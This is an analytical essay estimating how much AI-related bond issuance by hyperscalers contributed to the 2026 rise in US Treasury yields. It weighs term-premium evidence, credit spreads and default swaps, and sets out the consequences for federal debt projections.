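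Investors also expected some of the AI borrowing. Before the Treasury sold 10-year notes at 4.177% on 11 February, Wall Street was forecasting about $300 billion of AI-related bonds for 2026. To the extent that investors believed those forecasts, the February yield already reflected them. On 10 March, the busiest day on record for corporate bond sales, Amazon alone raised $37 billion. Deutsche Bank's analysts thought the sales put some upward pressure on the 10-year yield, but its high that day was 4.16%, slightly below the February auction yield (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds*).

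AI borrowing could have pushed yields up after February to the extent that it exceeded forecasts, and it exceeded them by a good deal. Companies had sold about $350 billion of AI-related bonds by August, according to TwentyFour. Fortune (2026) reported that S&P thought the hyperscalers alone were on pace for $400 billion over the full year. If AI-related bond sales reach $500 billion in 2026, the surprise since February is about $200 billion, or $240 billion in ten-year equivalents. The $240 billion is two-thirds of the $360 billion that De Vere and colleagues estimated for the whole year.

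### A rough estimate of the effect on yields

Economists have measured how much yields move when the amount of government debt investors have to hold changes, and their results give a rough idea of what AI borrowing could do. They usually state this effect per 1% of GDP. Semafor's *US bond yields face pressure* (2026) puts US government debt at $31 trillion, somewhat more than 100% of GDP. If GDP is roughly $31 trillion, $360 billion of ten-year equivalents is about 1.2% of it.

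*The Effect of Government Debt on Interest Rates* (2019), a Congressional Budget Office paper by Gamber and Seliski, estimates that an additional 1% of GDP in federal debt raises interest rates by 2 to 3 basis points in the long run. Another estimate comes from the Federal Reserve's bond purchases after the 2008 financial crisis, which were meant to lower long-term yields. Those purchases reduced the interest-rate risk that investors held, whereas the hyperscalers' borrowing adds to it. John Williams, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reviewed the research in *Monetary Policy at the Zero Lower Bound* (2014) and concluded that $600 billion of purchases lowered the 10-year yield by about 15 to 25 basis points. The Federal Reserve bought that amount in 2010 and 2011, when GDP was around $15 trillion, so the effect works out to 4 to 6 basis points for each 1% of GDP.

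The two rules, applied to 1.2% of GDP, give about 2 to 7 basis points. The 10-year yield rose by 94 basis points between the February auction and 24 September, so AI borrowing would explain between 2% and 7% of the rise. ING separately estimates that it explains about 5% of the rise in long-term yields.

The answer depends on how much supply investors have in mind. The table applies the lowest and highest rules to larger amounts.

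| Supply | Ten-year equivalents | Share of GDP | At 2 basis points per 1% | At 6 basis points per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February forecast for 2026 | $360 billion | 1.2% | 2 | 7 |
| Ramaswamy's 15% of Treasury supply | $435 billion | 1.4% | 3 | 8 |
| The same, plus $50 billion of swaps a quarter | $635 billion | 2.0% | 4 | 12 |
| Three years of bonds at the 15% pace | $1.3 trillion | 4.2% | 8 | 25 |
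| Three years of bonds and swaps | $1.9 trillion | 6.1% | 12 | 37 |

The three-year rows matter because investors look ahead. When the Federal Reserve announced its purchases, yields responded immediately to the total it planned to buy. If investors decided during 2026 that hyperscalers would keep selling long bonds until 2029, the yield could have adjusted to all of that supply within months. This is quite plausible, since Goldman Sachs expects AI-related borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. On the highest estimate, AI borrowing would account for 37 basis points, about two-fifths of the rise. But that estimate assumes investors expected none of this borrowing in February, when forecasts for 2026 were already at $300 billion.

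Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The calculation treats a hyperscaler's bond as a perfect substitute for a Treasury, which overstates the effect. But many of the bonds the Federal Reserve bought had less than ten years to run, so their effect per unit of duration was larger than the rule implies, perhaps by half. That would raise the top of the first row from 7 to about 10. Buyers of Treasuries are also more sensitive to price than a decade ago, now that hedge funds have replaced some foreign central banks. The Congressional Budget Office's rule partly reflects government debt displacing private investment, whereas the hyperscalers borrow to invest.

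None of these adjustments brings the estimated effect of AI borrowing close to the full 94-basis-point rise in the 10-year yield. For $360 billion of ten-year equivalents to explain the whole rise, each 1% of GDP in borrowing would have to add about 80 basis points. At that rate, a federal deficit of 6% of GDP would raise the yield by almost five percentage points every year.

Bank of America's estimate is much higher than this range. Mark reports that the bank attributed roughly 0.3 percentage points of the year's rise in the 10-year yield to the surge in corporate bond sales. That was more than half of the increase between February and mid-August, when the estimate began to circulate. But the estimate covers all corporate borrowing. Investment-grade sales were running about $400 billion ahead of 2025, and the hyperscalers' $207 billion increase, some of it in foreign currencies, was at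 most about half of that. Their share of the effect would be 15 basis points or less. The estimate also implies that each additional 1% of GDP in corporate bonds adds about 23 basis points, roughly four times the top of the range from the Federal Reserve's purchases. Investors already near their limits might respond that strongly, but a secondhand figure from a blog is not enough evidence for it.

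AMRO measured the effect from market prices instead. In a sample of 14 deals since January 2023, the 10-year yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on days when hyperscalers announced bonds than on other days. The sample includes the heavy borrowing of autumn 2025, so not all 14 deals came after February 2026. If they had, and none of the effect had worn off, they would have added 53 basis points, more than half of the rise. But AMRO cites research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that the effect of a deal is short-lived. That would make sense, because a bank that has agreed to sell $25 billion of bonds for Amazon may sell Treasuries to protect itself and buy them back once investors have taken the new bonds. AMRO also notes that traders often see large deals coming. When they do, some of the rise happens before the announcement, and AMRO's estimate is too low.

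## What bond prices show about the cause

If AI bond sales pushed up the 10-year Treasury yield, most of the rise should be in the term premium. If an AI investment boom pushed it up, expected short-term rates and the real yield should both have risen. An inflation scare should raise expected inflation, and also expected short-term rates if investors think the Federal Reserve will respond.

In practice these predictions overlap. A glut of long bonds also raises real yields, which are the yields on inflation-protected notes, because those notes have duration too. If investors trust the Federal Reserve to bring inflation back to 2%, an oil shock can raise expected short-term rates while expected inflation over ten years hardly changes. The rise then appears in the real yield, as it would in an investment boom.

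| Cause | Term premium | Expected short-term rates | Real yield | Breakeven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bond sales | Up | Little change | Up | Little change |
| AI investment boom | Little change | Up | Up | Little change |
| Inflation scare | Up a little | Up | Up if investors expect a strong Federal Reserve response | Up, unless they expect the response to work |
| Federal deficits | Up | Up a little | Up | Little change |

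Deficits and AI bond sales have nearly the same effects on the yield, so splitting it into its components can't separate the two. The split can help separate the effects of AI borrowing from those of AI investment.

### The rise from February to May

The 10-year yield rose by about 51 basis points between 27 February, the last business day before the war with Iran, and 27 May. Karoui, the PIMCO strategist, attributed 38 of those basis points to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to a higher term premium. Karoui concluded that investors had changed their expectations of the Federal Reserve, and that AI borrowing had little to do with the rise.

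On these figures, AI bond sales can't have added much more than 13 basis points by late May, even if nothing else raised the term premium. Other things probably did, since the war made inflation harder to predict and the government was borrowing heavily. The size of the AI borrowing suggests an effect of a few basis points, which is well within that limit.

The split comes from a model that Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch developed at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. It summarizes the yields at all maturities with three numbers, which are their general level, the slope from short to long maturities, and the curvature in between. Economists estimate from past data how these numbers usually change, and use those estimates to forecast the short-term rate over the next ten years. The average of the forecast rates is the expected-rate component, and the rest of the actual yield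 is the term premium.

Any error in the forecast therefore becomes an error in the estimated term premium. The hardest part of the forecast is estimating how quickly short-term rates return to normal. Suppose the short-term rate rises by one percentage point and the 10-year yield by 0.6 points. If the short-term rate's gap from normal usually halves every year, the rate will average only about 0.14 points higher over the decade, so the term premium must have risen by the other 0.46 points. If the gap halves every five years, the rate will average 0.54 points higher and the term premium has risen by just 0.06 points.

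Past data can't settle which speed is right, because interest rates sometimes stay high or low for a decade or more and there have been few such episodes. Some economists add surveys of professional forecasters to their models, which changes the estimate again. The Dallas Fed economists therefore ran their swap-rate test on three estimates of the term premium.

The San Francisco model attributes 38 basis points of the spring rise to expected rates and 13 to the term premium. If it understates the term premium by about 13 basis points, which is not a large error for this kind of model, the term premium would account for half of the rise. It is therefore safer to conclude that expected rates account for most of the rise than to rely on the exact split.

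Karoui's split is also much less informative about AI investment than about AI borrowing. If data center construction keeps demand high, investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rate higher, and the model includes this effect in the 38 basis points. The rise began with the war, which suggests that oil triggered it, but during those months investors were also learning how much the technology companies planned to build.

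### The climb above 5%

On 27 May the 10-year yield was still well below 5%. The difference between the 10-year and 30-year yields gives a rough idea of what changed afterward without relying on a model. The May, August and 1 October figures are daily highs, so the two yields may not have reached them at the same moment.

| Date (2026) | 10-year yield | 30-year yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
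| Late May | 4.7% | 5.2% | 0.5 points |
| 18 August | 4.75% | 5.34% | 0.59 points |
| About 1 October | 5.34% | 5.69% | 0.35 points |
| 15 October | 5.10% | 5.43% | 0.33 points |

Between May and August the 30-year yield rose more than the 10-year, which would happen if buyers of very long bonds were becoming scarce. The government's deficits, the hyperscalers' 30-year bonds, or both could have caused such a shortage. The 10-year yield stayed within its usual range at first. In August, PIMCO's *What’s Pushing Long-Term Bond Yields Higher* attributed this partly to recent job and inflation figures that were weaker than forecast, and to the fact that many investors had already bet on lower bond prices, which tends to limit a disorderly sell-off.

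From 18 August to the start of October, the 10-year yield rose by about 59 basis points and the 30-year yield by only 35. A 30-year bond also pays interest during its first ten years, so if investors want a higher return only for those years, its yield rises a little over half as much as the 10-year yield. That would account for about 31 of the 35 basis points, which means investors hardly raised the return they wanted for years 11 to 30.

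If a glut of 30-year hyperscaler bonds had pushed the 10-year yield above 5%, the 30-year yield should have risen at least as fast. Instead, the difference between the two yields shrank by about 24 basis points. The Treasury's larger buybacks of long bonds may have held the 30-year yield down, but when the Treasury announced them on 19 August, that yield fell by only 3 basis points more than the 10-year.

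The later climb looks more like the result of a change in what investors expected from the Federal Reserve. After Warsh's Jackson Hole speech, investors saw about a 60% chance of a rate increase in September and expected increases totaling roughly 0.6 percentage points by the middle of 2027, according to a PIMCO commentary on Advisor Perspectives. By 15 October the two-year Treasury yield was 4.77%, about 0.9 percentage points above the middle of the Fed's target range. Two-year yields include little term premium, so investors were expecting several more increases, while the median Fed official had projected about one.

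The term premium on 10-year notes may still have risen. But the 10-year yield was only a third of a percentage point above the two-year yield, so the premium can't have been very large unless investors expected short-term rates to fall a long way later in the decade.

### Real yields and inflation compensation

At the start of October, the 10-year yield of 5.34% consisted of a real yield of about 2.9% and breakeven inflation of about 2.4%. The yield had risen 116 basis points since the February auction. Breakeven inflation could have accounted for half of that rise only if it had been below 1.9% in February, which is hard to believe after almost five years of inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. Even if breakeven inflation had been 2% in February, the real yield would account for about 72 of the 116 basis points.

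The pattern was visible much earlier and in other countries. In mid-August, Reuters reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that inflation-adjusted borrowing costs had reached their highest in more than a decade across major economies. According to BNN Bloomberg, Jonathan Hill, head of US inflation strategy at Barclays, told Reuters in June that long-term inflation expectations usually rise sharply in an inflation scare but had stayed fairly contained this time. Hill thought this was consistent with an AI boom that increases demand for capital now and may lower inflation later by raising productivity.

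A higher real yield with stable breakeven inflation is consistent with an AI boom, but an oil shock could produce the same pattern. Suppose that after an oil shock, investors expect the Federal Reserve to hold its rate one percentage point higher for five years and to bring inflation down within a year or two. The 10-year real yield would rise by about half a point, and breakeven inflation would hardly move. An AI boom that raised the neutral rate by half a point for the whole decade would have the same effect. Stable breakeven inflation shows that investors still trusted the 2% target, but not why they expected higher real rates.

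An oil shock should raise expected interest rates for a few years, while a lasting rise in growth should raise them for much longer. Investors' required return for the years after 2036 barely changed in September. That fits a temporary tightening better than permanently faster growth, though it could also fit an investment boom that ends within ten years.

### Yields on days when hyperscalers announce bonds

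AMRO studied 14 hyperscaler bond announcements, using data that runs to October 2026. The 10-year Treasury yield rose 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, and AMRO split this extra rise in two ways. When it separated the term premium from expected short-term rates, the term premium accounted for about 2.5 basis points. When it separated real yields from breakeven inflation, real yields accounted for about 3.1. The changes in expected short-term rates and breakeven inflation were too small to distinguish from chance, according to Newsroom America.

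About two-thirds of the announcement effect was therefore term premium, compared with a quarter of the spring rise that Karoui studied. If the hyperscalers' bonds had caused most of that rise, the term premium's share of it should have been closer to two-thirds. If every increase caused by bond supply is two-thirds term premium, and nothing else moves the term premium, the 13 basis points of term premium that Karoui found imply that bond supply, including the government's, caused about 20 of the 51 basis points. This estimate is rough because the two studies may measure the term premium differently.

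In their study, AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Fan Xia say they think both bond supply and AI investment contributed, and they cite higher real yields as a sign of investment. That evidence is weak because a higher term premium also raises real yields. Higher expected short-term rates would be better evidence of an investment effect, but AMRO didn't find a significant change in them.

Lu and Xia also found that Treasury yields generally moved little on settlement days, when investors hand over the cash and receive the bonds. This fits the view that investors adjust prices when they learn how much interest-rate risk is coming, and it counts against the idea that bond sales raise yields by using up a fixed pool of money.

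Karoui's September study, summarized by 钛媒体, found that six surprise deals had little effect on yields or the term premium, although surprises should have the largest effects. This is hard to reconcile with AMRO's result. AMRO's estimate may be too high because companies like to announce bonds on calm days, when investors are happy to take risks and Treasury yields often rise anyway. Karoui's estimate may be too low because the study used days on which the borrower's existing bonds had fallen sharply. Some investors probably bought Treasuries for safety on those days, which would hide any upward pressure on yields from the new bonds.

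### ING's estimate

ING strategists attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, but on 1 October they still considered inflation and government deficits the main reasons. They attributed about 70% of the AI effect to expected productivity growth and about 25% to corporate borrowing. That amounts to roughly 13 basis points for productivity and 5 for borrowing, out of the 94-basis-point rise between the February auction and 24 September.

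The News International reported the 70% and 25% figures without a method, so they are probably more a judgment than a measurement. ING's July note, *Curve pivots and steady spreads* (2026), called the link between high long-term real rates and the technology boom "seemingly tenuous" and said it is not easy to see in the ups and downs of bond yields. Because the link is hard to see in the data, it is also hard to divide into percentages.

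ING's October comment draws support from the dot-com boom, when the 10-year real yield reached 4%, against about 2.9% now. ING thinks the case for higher productivity is "arguably" stronger today. The US government was running budget surpluses by the end of that boom, so deficits are a poor explanation for the 4%, which helps ING's case. But the Treasury had sold its first inflation-protected securities only in 1997, and they were hard to trade, so part of their yield compensated investors for that. The comparison suggests that AI could push real yields higher, but doesn't show that it already has.

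Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank made a similar but more cautious argument in August. He said higher long-term yields may partly reflect an expected productivity boom, as well as worries about inflation and government debt (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). PIMCO disagreed, because long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI model releases.

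In July, ING forecast that long-term real rates would stay high in the second half of the year, which they did. It also expected the Federal Reserve to leave its rate unchanged for a long time and long-term yields to tend to rise relative to shorter ones. Instead, the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September, and the 10-year yield rose faster than the 30-year. Changed expectations of monetary policy therefore probably explain much of the rise that ING hadn't foreseen.

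### Hyperscaler spreads and default insurance

Suppose investors will buy another $50 billion of hyperscaler bonds only if those bonds yield 0.4 percentage points more. If investors treat the bonds as interchangeable with Treasuries, Treasury yields also rise by 0.4 points and the credit spread stays the same. If they treat the bonds as a separate kind of asset, Treasury yields don't change and the spread widens by 0.4 points.

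Hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 30 basis points in 2026, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*. AI borrowers sold nearly a quarter of the dollar bonds issued by nonfinancial companies, yet other companies' spreads did not widen meaningfully. PIMCO concluded in a commentary on Advisor Perspectives that the market was absorbing the AI supply shock "at its source".

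The extra cost was largest for the longest bonds. Karoui subtracted the spread on each company's 10-year bonds from the spread on its 30-year bonds. By late May this difference had grown for hyperscalers, which had sold a lot of 30-year debt, but not for other nonfinancial companies.

The companies selling the additional bonds had to offer wider spreads, which weakens Ed Yardeni's August argument that Treasury yields had to rise because corporate spreads had barely moved. Still, wider spreads don't prove that Treasury yields were unaffected, because pressure that raises Treasury and corporate yields equally doesn't change the spread between them. BNY shows 30-year Treasury yields rising at the same time as the spreads on 30-year hyperscaler bonds.

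Wider spreads may also mean that investors are more worried about default. A credit default swap works like insurance against default: the buyer pays a yearly fee and is compensated if the company fails to pay its debts. The fee for five-year protection on Oracle's debt rose from about 30 to 150 basis points in the year to June, or from $30,000 to $150,000 a year on $10 million of debt. If bondholders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the default risk covered by the fee rose from about 0.5% to 2.5% a year.

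Investors probably didn't think the risk was quite that high. MSCI notes that banks buy this protection to stay within their limits on lending to any one company, and that for most hyperscalers its price has risen even more than bond spreads. A bank that has reached its limit may pay more than the default risk alone would justify.

### Dollar and euro bonds of the same company

Comparing a company's dollar bonds with its euro bonds helps separate default risk from supply. Amazon and Alphabet have both sold bonds in the two currencies, and each company is equally likely to default on either. In *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade*, Karoui (2026) matched their euro bonds with dollar bonds of the same duration and tracked the spreads from March to early August. Spreads on both widened in the spring and later narrowed, but the dollar bonds generally did worse.

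Supply can explain that difference more easily than default risk can. By early August, hyperscalers made up 4.8% of the main index of investment-grade dollar bonds but only 1.2% of the euro index. Their share of the dollar index was 2.9% in 2021. Karoui sees signs of fatigue among buyers of dollar bonds.

Some dollar bonds also weakened much more than the index. Karoui counted the bonds whose spreads had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index over two months. In late July they made up almost 6% of the dollar market, weighted by duration, a share last reached after the tariff announcements of April 2025. That share fell to about 3% by early August. The same measure for euro bonds barely changed over the period.

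The comparison is good evidence that heavy supply can lower the price of a safe company's bonds. This supports the argument that AI borrowing affects yields, because it shows that investors' demand is limited. But Karoui compared spreads, which exclude any increase in Treasury yields, so the comparison can't show whether the supply of dollar bonds raised those too. It also covers only two companies over five months.

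### Whether wider spreads protect the Treasury

MSCI argues that the wider spreads make hyperscaler bonds compete less directly with Treasuries. Its reasoning is that as a hyperscaler's spread moves toward that of an ordinary company, fewer investors see its bonds as a replacement for Treasuries. MSCI was responding in September to a Bloomberg article, republished by National Mortgage News, in which many investors and analysts said that AI debt was straining the market's capacity to absorb bonds.

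That argument holds for investors who mainly want safety, but it applies much less to interest-rate risk. A hyperscaler's 30-year bond has almost the same duration at a spread of 1.2 percentage points as at 0.9, so an insurer that buys it uses up about the same amount of its capacity to hold long bonds. The pressure on the term premium that the Dallas Fed economists described would continue even if nobody saw Amazon's bonds as a substitute for Treasuries.

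MSCI accepts part of this, saying that the scale of hyperscaler borrowing could raise yields on all debt even without direct competition. It also expects future borrowing to be limited, because wider spreads make debt more expensive for the companies and banks may be close to the most hyperscaler business they can support.

Higher interest rates had done little to limit the hyperscalers' borrowing by then. TwentyFour Asset Management puts the companies' average return on invested capital over 20 years at 17.75%, far above the 5.5% to 7% they pay on long bonds. Past returns on search engines and online advertising may be a poor guide to future returns on data centers. But as long as the companies expect similar returns, a further rise of 30 basis points in their interest rates won't stop them from borrowing.

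Prices changed more for weaker borrowers. In late September, bonds that depend on a hyperscaler's rent for a data center yielded nearly 180 basis points more than comparable bonds issued by the hyperscalers themselves. By 10 November the difference had narrowed to about 146 basis points, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄*. Karoui expected it to narrow further because permit limits and higher costs were delaying construction and so reducing the number of new bonds.

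Much of the evidence against crowding out comes from PIMCO, which invests in both AI bonds and Treasuries. That doesn't make its research wrong, but PIMCO has a lot of its clients' money in AI bonds. It put about $10 billion into financing an Oracle data center in Michigan and has since sold about half of its position, according to 杨 in *AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. By late October, those bonds had fallen from an issue price of 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88.

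### The October sell-off

In the week of 12 October, two-year swap rates jumped by 20 basis points after US inflation figures came in higher than expected. The whole increase disappeared within hours as investors turned their attention to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and has borrowed heavily to build its data centers (Smith, 2026, *The AI-inflation tug of war that’s driving markets crazy*).

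CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner estimated that data center operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. On 15 October the 10-year Treasury yield fell 9 basis points to 5.10%, and the 30-year yield fell 10 basis points to 5.43%. Technology shares also came under pressure during the month.

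Yardeni (2026) concluded in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that investors were lowering their growth forecasts because the AI boom might slow. On this reading, strong growth had raised yields earlier, and doubts about growth were now bringing them down. In August, Yardeni had put more weight on investors choosing corporate bonds over Treasuries.

The episode fits that August argument too. If lenders become reluctant to finance data centers, companies will sell fewer long bonds, and investors will have less interest-rate risk to absorb. It also fits the Federal Reserve explanation, because a weaker economy would need fewer rate increases. PIMCO's commentary on Advisor Perspectives offers a simpler explanation, that frightened investors sold shares and bought Treasuries for safety. They would have done the same after a bank failure, whatever had caused the earlier rise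 in yields.

The speed of the reversal suggests that investors thought AI mattered for the Federal Reserve's next decisions. Smith notes that, within hours, they added almost a full quarter-point rate increase to their expectations and then removed it. But a big enough scare in any large industry could have that effect.

The October fall in yields is harder to explain by deficits. A slower AI boom would reduce tax revenue and worsen the government's finances, so investors worried mainly about deficits should have asked for higher yields on long bonds, but they accepted lower ones. The 30-year yield fell slightly more than the 10-year, so the return investors wanted for years 11 to 30 must have fallen by about 11 basis points.

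Three weeks later, AI shares fell again after the midterm elections. The two-year and 10-year yields declined, but the rate for the ten years starting a decade later did not, which Brooks took as evidence that deficits were keeping it up. The same test would have pointed toward AI on 15 October, when distant rates fell along with the others. Brooks also cited the 6 November jobs report, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs against a forecast of 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, which Brooks considered more than one would expect if AI were a big part of US growth.

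## How the AI boom bears on the US government's credit

If inflation rises or long bonds become harder to sell, investors want a higher yield even when they are sure the government will repay. If they start to fear a default, they want more on top. If they saw a 1% chance each year that the Treasury would default and cost them half of their money, they would ask for about half a percentage point more. That is a little over half of the rise in the 10-year yield between the February auction and 24 September.

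AI spending could raise the government's borrowing costs without raising fears about its credit. It could also improve the government's finances if it makes the economy grow faster.

### Ratings and default insurance

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The three large agencies all once gave the US government their top grade, but S&P lowered it by one step in 2011, Fitch in 2023 and Moody's in May 2025. The Moody's downgrade came months before the hyperscalers began borrowing heavily, so AI debt can't have caused any of the three downgrades.

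When S&P reaffirmed its lower US rating in August 2025, it expected tariff revenue to offset much of the cost of that year's tax cuts. A year later tariff revenue was falling and the Treasury was paying refunds, which is a better reason to worry about the rating than anything the hyperscalers have done.

Investors can also buy credit default swaps on the US government. Five-year protection cost 37 basis points in November 2025, according to *US government credit default swap spreads tick lower* (2025), a Reuters report published in New India Abroad. Protection on Oracle's debt cost about 150 basis points in June 2026. The US figure predates the rise in yields, so it is only a baseline for judging 2026.

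Even a large increase in the insurance fee since then would be hard to interpret, because the fee rises with yields even when default is no more likely. After a default, the insurance pays the difference between a bond's face value and the market price of the cheapest eligible Treasury. Old bonds with low coupons are very cheap simply because yields have risen, and the Treasury bought some back in August at 52 cents on the dollar. An insured investor could therefore collect 48 cents on the dollar even if the government paid in full a few days late. If the chance of default is 0.5% a year, a fair fee is 20 basis points when the cheapest bond trades at 60 cents and 24 when it trades at 52.

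The fee also depends a lot on politics. It usually rises when Congress is slow to lift the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. Economists at the Chicago Fed studied one such rise, which happened in the first half of 2023. Congress set the ceiling at $41.1 trillion in July 2025. Total debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026 and is growing by about $2 trillion a year, so the government will probably reach the limit in 2027. The fee could rise then, whatever happens to AI.

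The US government owes dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create, so it need never run out of money to repay its debt. Lenders who distrust its finances therefore have more reason to fear inflation, which would reduce what their dollars buy, than default. Breakeven inflation of about 2.4% at the start of October suggests that few of them expected high inflation. When technology shares and AI bonds fell in mid-October, investors bought Treasuries, which suggests they didn't doubt the government's ability to pay.

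### The debt equation

The government replaces most of its old debt with new debt, so lenders care less about the total than about whether it grows faster than the economy. Economists track this with a simple equation:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

The debt ratio is the debt held by the public as a percentage of GDP. The average interest rate on all of that debt is r, and the growth rate of nominal GDP, which includes inflation, is g. The primary deficit is the budget deficit excluding interest payments, also as a percentage of GDP.

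The economist Nouriel Roubini writes in *Can Bond Vigilantes Prevent the Next Debt Crisis?* that growth can fix most debt problems, because the ratio of debt to GDP falls over time if the interest rate on the debt (r) is below the economy's growth rate (g) and the primary deficit is not too large. Over the past 15 years, the US government paid an average of 0.9% on its debt after inflation while the economy grew by 2.2%, Fortune (2026) reported in March. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects r to reach g in 2031, at about 3.8%, and to exceed it afterward. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits, warns in *CBO Projects Possible Debt Spiral, as R Exceeds G* that this could lead to a debt spiral, in which interest adds to the debt and the larger debt adds to interest.

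The table starts with debt at 100% of GDP, close to the actual ratio, and sets both the interest rate on the debt (r) and the economy's growth rate (g) at 3.8%. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, is 3% of GDP. This is based on fiscal 2026, when the government borrowed about $1.99 trillion and, according to Ma, spent $1.05 trillion on interest, leaving a primary deficit of about $0.94 trillion.

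| Case | r | g | Debt ratio after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 3.8% | 3.8% | 103.0% | 130% |
| AI raises both by one point | 4.8% | 4.8% | 103.0% | 130% |
| AI raises only r | 4.8% | 3.8% | 104.0% | 141% |
| AI raises only g | 3.8% | 4.8% | 102.0% | 120% |

In this equation, faster growth from AI improves the debt ratio only if interest rates rise by less than growth does. But under the household formula from the investment view, r = ρ + γg, with γ at 1.5, an extra point of growth eventually raises the real interest rate by 1.5 points. The debt ratio would then reach 103.5% after a year instead of 103%, unless growth also reduced the primary deficit.

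With r at 3.8% and a primary deficit of 3% of GDP, nominal GDP would have to grow by about 7% a year for growth alone to hold the debt ratio at 100%. The CBO forecasts a ratio of 120% in 2036, lower than the table shows, because it expects r to be below g until 2031 and primary deficits to be smaller.

### Why higher yields reach the budget slowly

The r in the equation is the average interest rate on all outstanding debt, so it rises only as the government replaces old notes and borrows more. In August 2020 the Treasury sold 10-year notes with a coupon of 0.625%, so it pays $6.25 million a year in interest on each billion dollars until the notes mature in August 2030. If it then has to replace them at 5%, the annual cost will rise to $50 million.

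Tully reported in May that about $7.5 trillion of Treasuries were due within 12 months and that the government needed about $2 trillion more to cover its deficit. If yields at every maturity were one point higher, the interest on that $9.5 trillion would be $95 billion a year higher by the end of the 12 months. That would add only about 0.3 points to the average rate on $32 trillion of debt. But the average rate is about 3.3%, far below what new notes pay, so the interest bill will keep growing for years even if yields stop rising.

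Because of the delay, the order of events matters. If AI raised growth right away, g would rise by one point in the first year and r by only 0.3, and the debt ratio would end the year at 102.3%. But investors can push up yields as soon as they expect faster growth, perhaps years before it arrives. The ratio would then be 103.3% after the first year, and the government would keep paying higher interest while it waited for the growth.

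Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, a post for the International Monetary Fund, note that several rich countries are refinancing more of their debt at shorter maturities, so central bank rate increases reach their budgets faster. If the Treasury pays for its buybacks with short-term bills, rate increases will also reach the US budget faster.

### What higher rates cost

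In February, the CBO forecast that the 10-year yield would average 4.1% in 2026 and 4.3% to 4.4% in later years, according to its *By the Numbers* (2026). Even at those rates, federal net interest would rise from $970 billion (3.2% of GDP) in 2025 to $2.1 trillion (4.6% of GDP) in 2036, according to CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

By 8 October the 10-year yield was more than one percentage point above the forecast, and the three-month rate was about 0.95 points above it. That day the CBO published estimates of what higher rates would cost, and CRFB's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026) summarizes them. The middle row comes from CRFB's *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* (2026), which used the CBO's online tool.

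| Interest rates above the February forecast | Added deficits through 2036 | Debt ratio in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | | 120% |
| 0.5 points | Nearly $2 trillion | 124% |
| 1 point | $3.5 trillion | About 128% |
| 1.5 points | $6 trillion | 133% |

The middle row is closest to what would happen if rates stayed at their early October level. Interest would reach $2.7 trillion in 2036, nearly 6% of GDP. The gap widens over time because the government borrows to pay the extra interest and then pays interest on that borrowing. Ma (2026), in *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*, puts the debt at 222% of GDP in 2056 if rates are one percentage point higher, compared with 175% in the CBO's main forecast.

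Some published projections are higher. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect US interest payments of 5.7% of GDP as early as 2031, but their figure probably includes state and local governments. In *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*, Pringle (2026) reports federal interest of $200 billion a month by 2036, or $2.4 trillion a year. That is above the February forecast and may reflect autumn interest rates.

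AI borrowing accounts for only a small part of these costs. According to the CRFB, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in all interest rates adds $387 billion to deficits through 2036. If hyperscaler bonds added 0.05 points, as ING's estimate implies, the cost would be about $190 billion. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) projects deficits totaling $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036, so AI borrowing would add less than 1%. This probably overstates the effect, because the calculation also raises rates on short-term bills, while corporate bond sales mostly affect long-term yields.

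Expected productivity growth accounts for most of the AI effect that ING estimates, and adds perhaps $500 billion by the same calculation. Whether that damages the government's credit depends on whether the growth arrives. If it doesn't, the government faces "a higher interest bill without the revenues needed to pay it", Miller (2026) writes in *Persistently Higher Treasury Yields Could Add Trillions to the Debt* for the Cato Institute, which favors spending cuts.

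### The case that AI growth will ease the debt

Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that growth is necessary to avoid a fiscal crisis. The investment firm Apollo went further in 2025, suggesting that "AI could solve the US fiscal problem", according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Apollo based this on a CBO scenario in which productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than expected and debt levels off at 113% of GDP without spending cuts or tax increases.

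The same half point would no longer be enough. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) applied it to the CBO's newer projections and found that it would lower the debt ratio after 30 years by 39 points, from 175% to 136%. The benefit has hardly shrunk since 2025, but the CBO's long-term debt forecast has risen from the 156% it stood at when Apollo made its suggestion.

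Taxes account for only about 2 of the 39 points taken off the debt ratio, because revenue grows roughly in line with the economy and is only 0.14 points higher as a share of GDP after three decades. About 30 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Once people retire, their Social Security benefits rise with prices, not wages, so they fall behind workers when wages grow faster. Spending on defense, schools and transport also shrinks relative to GDP in the projections.

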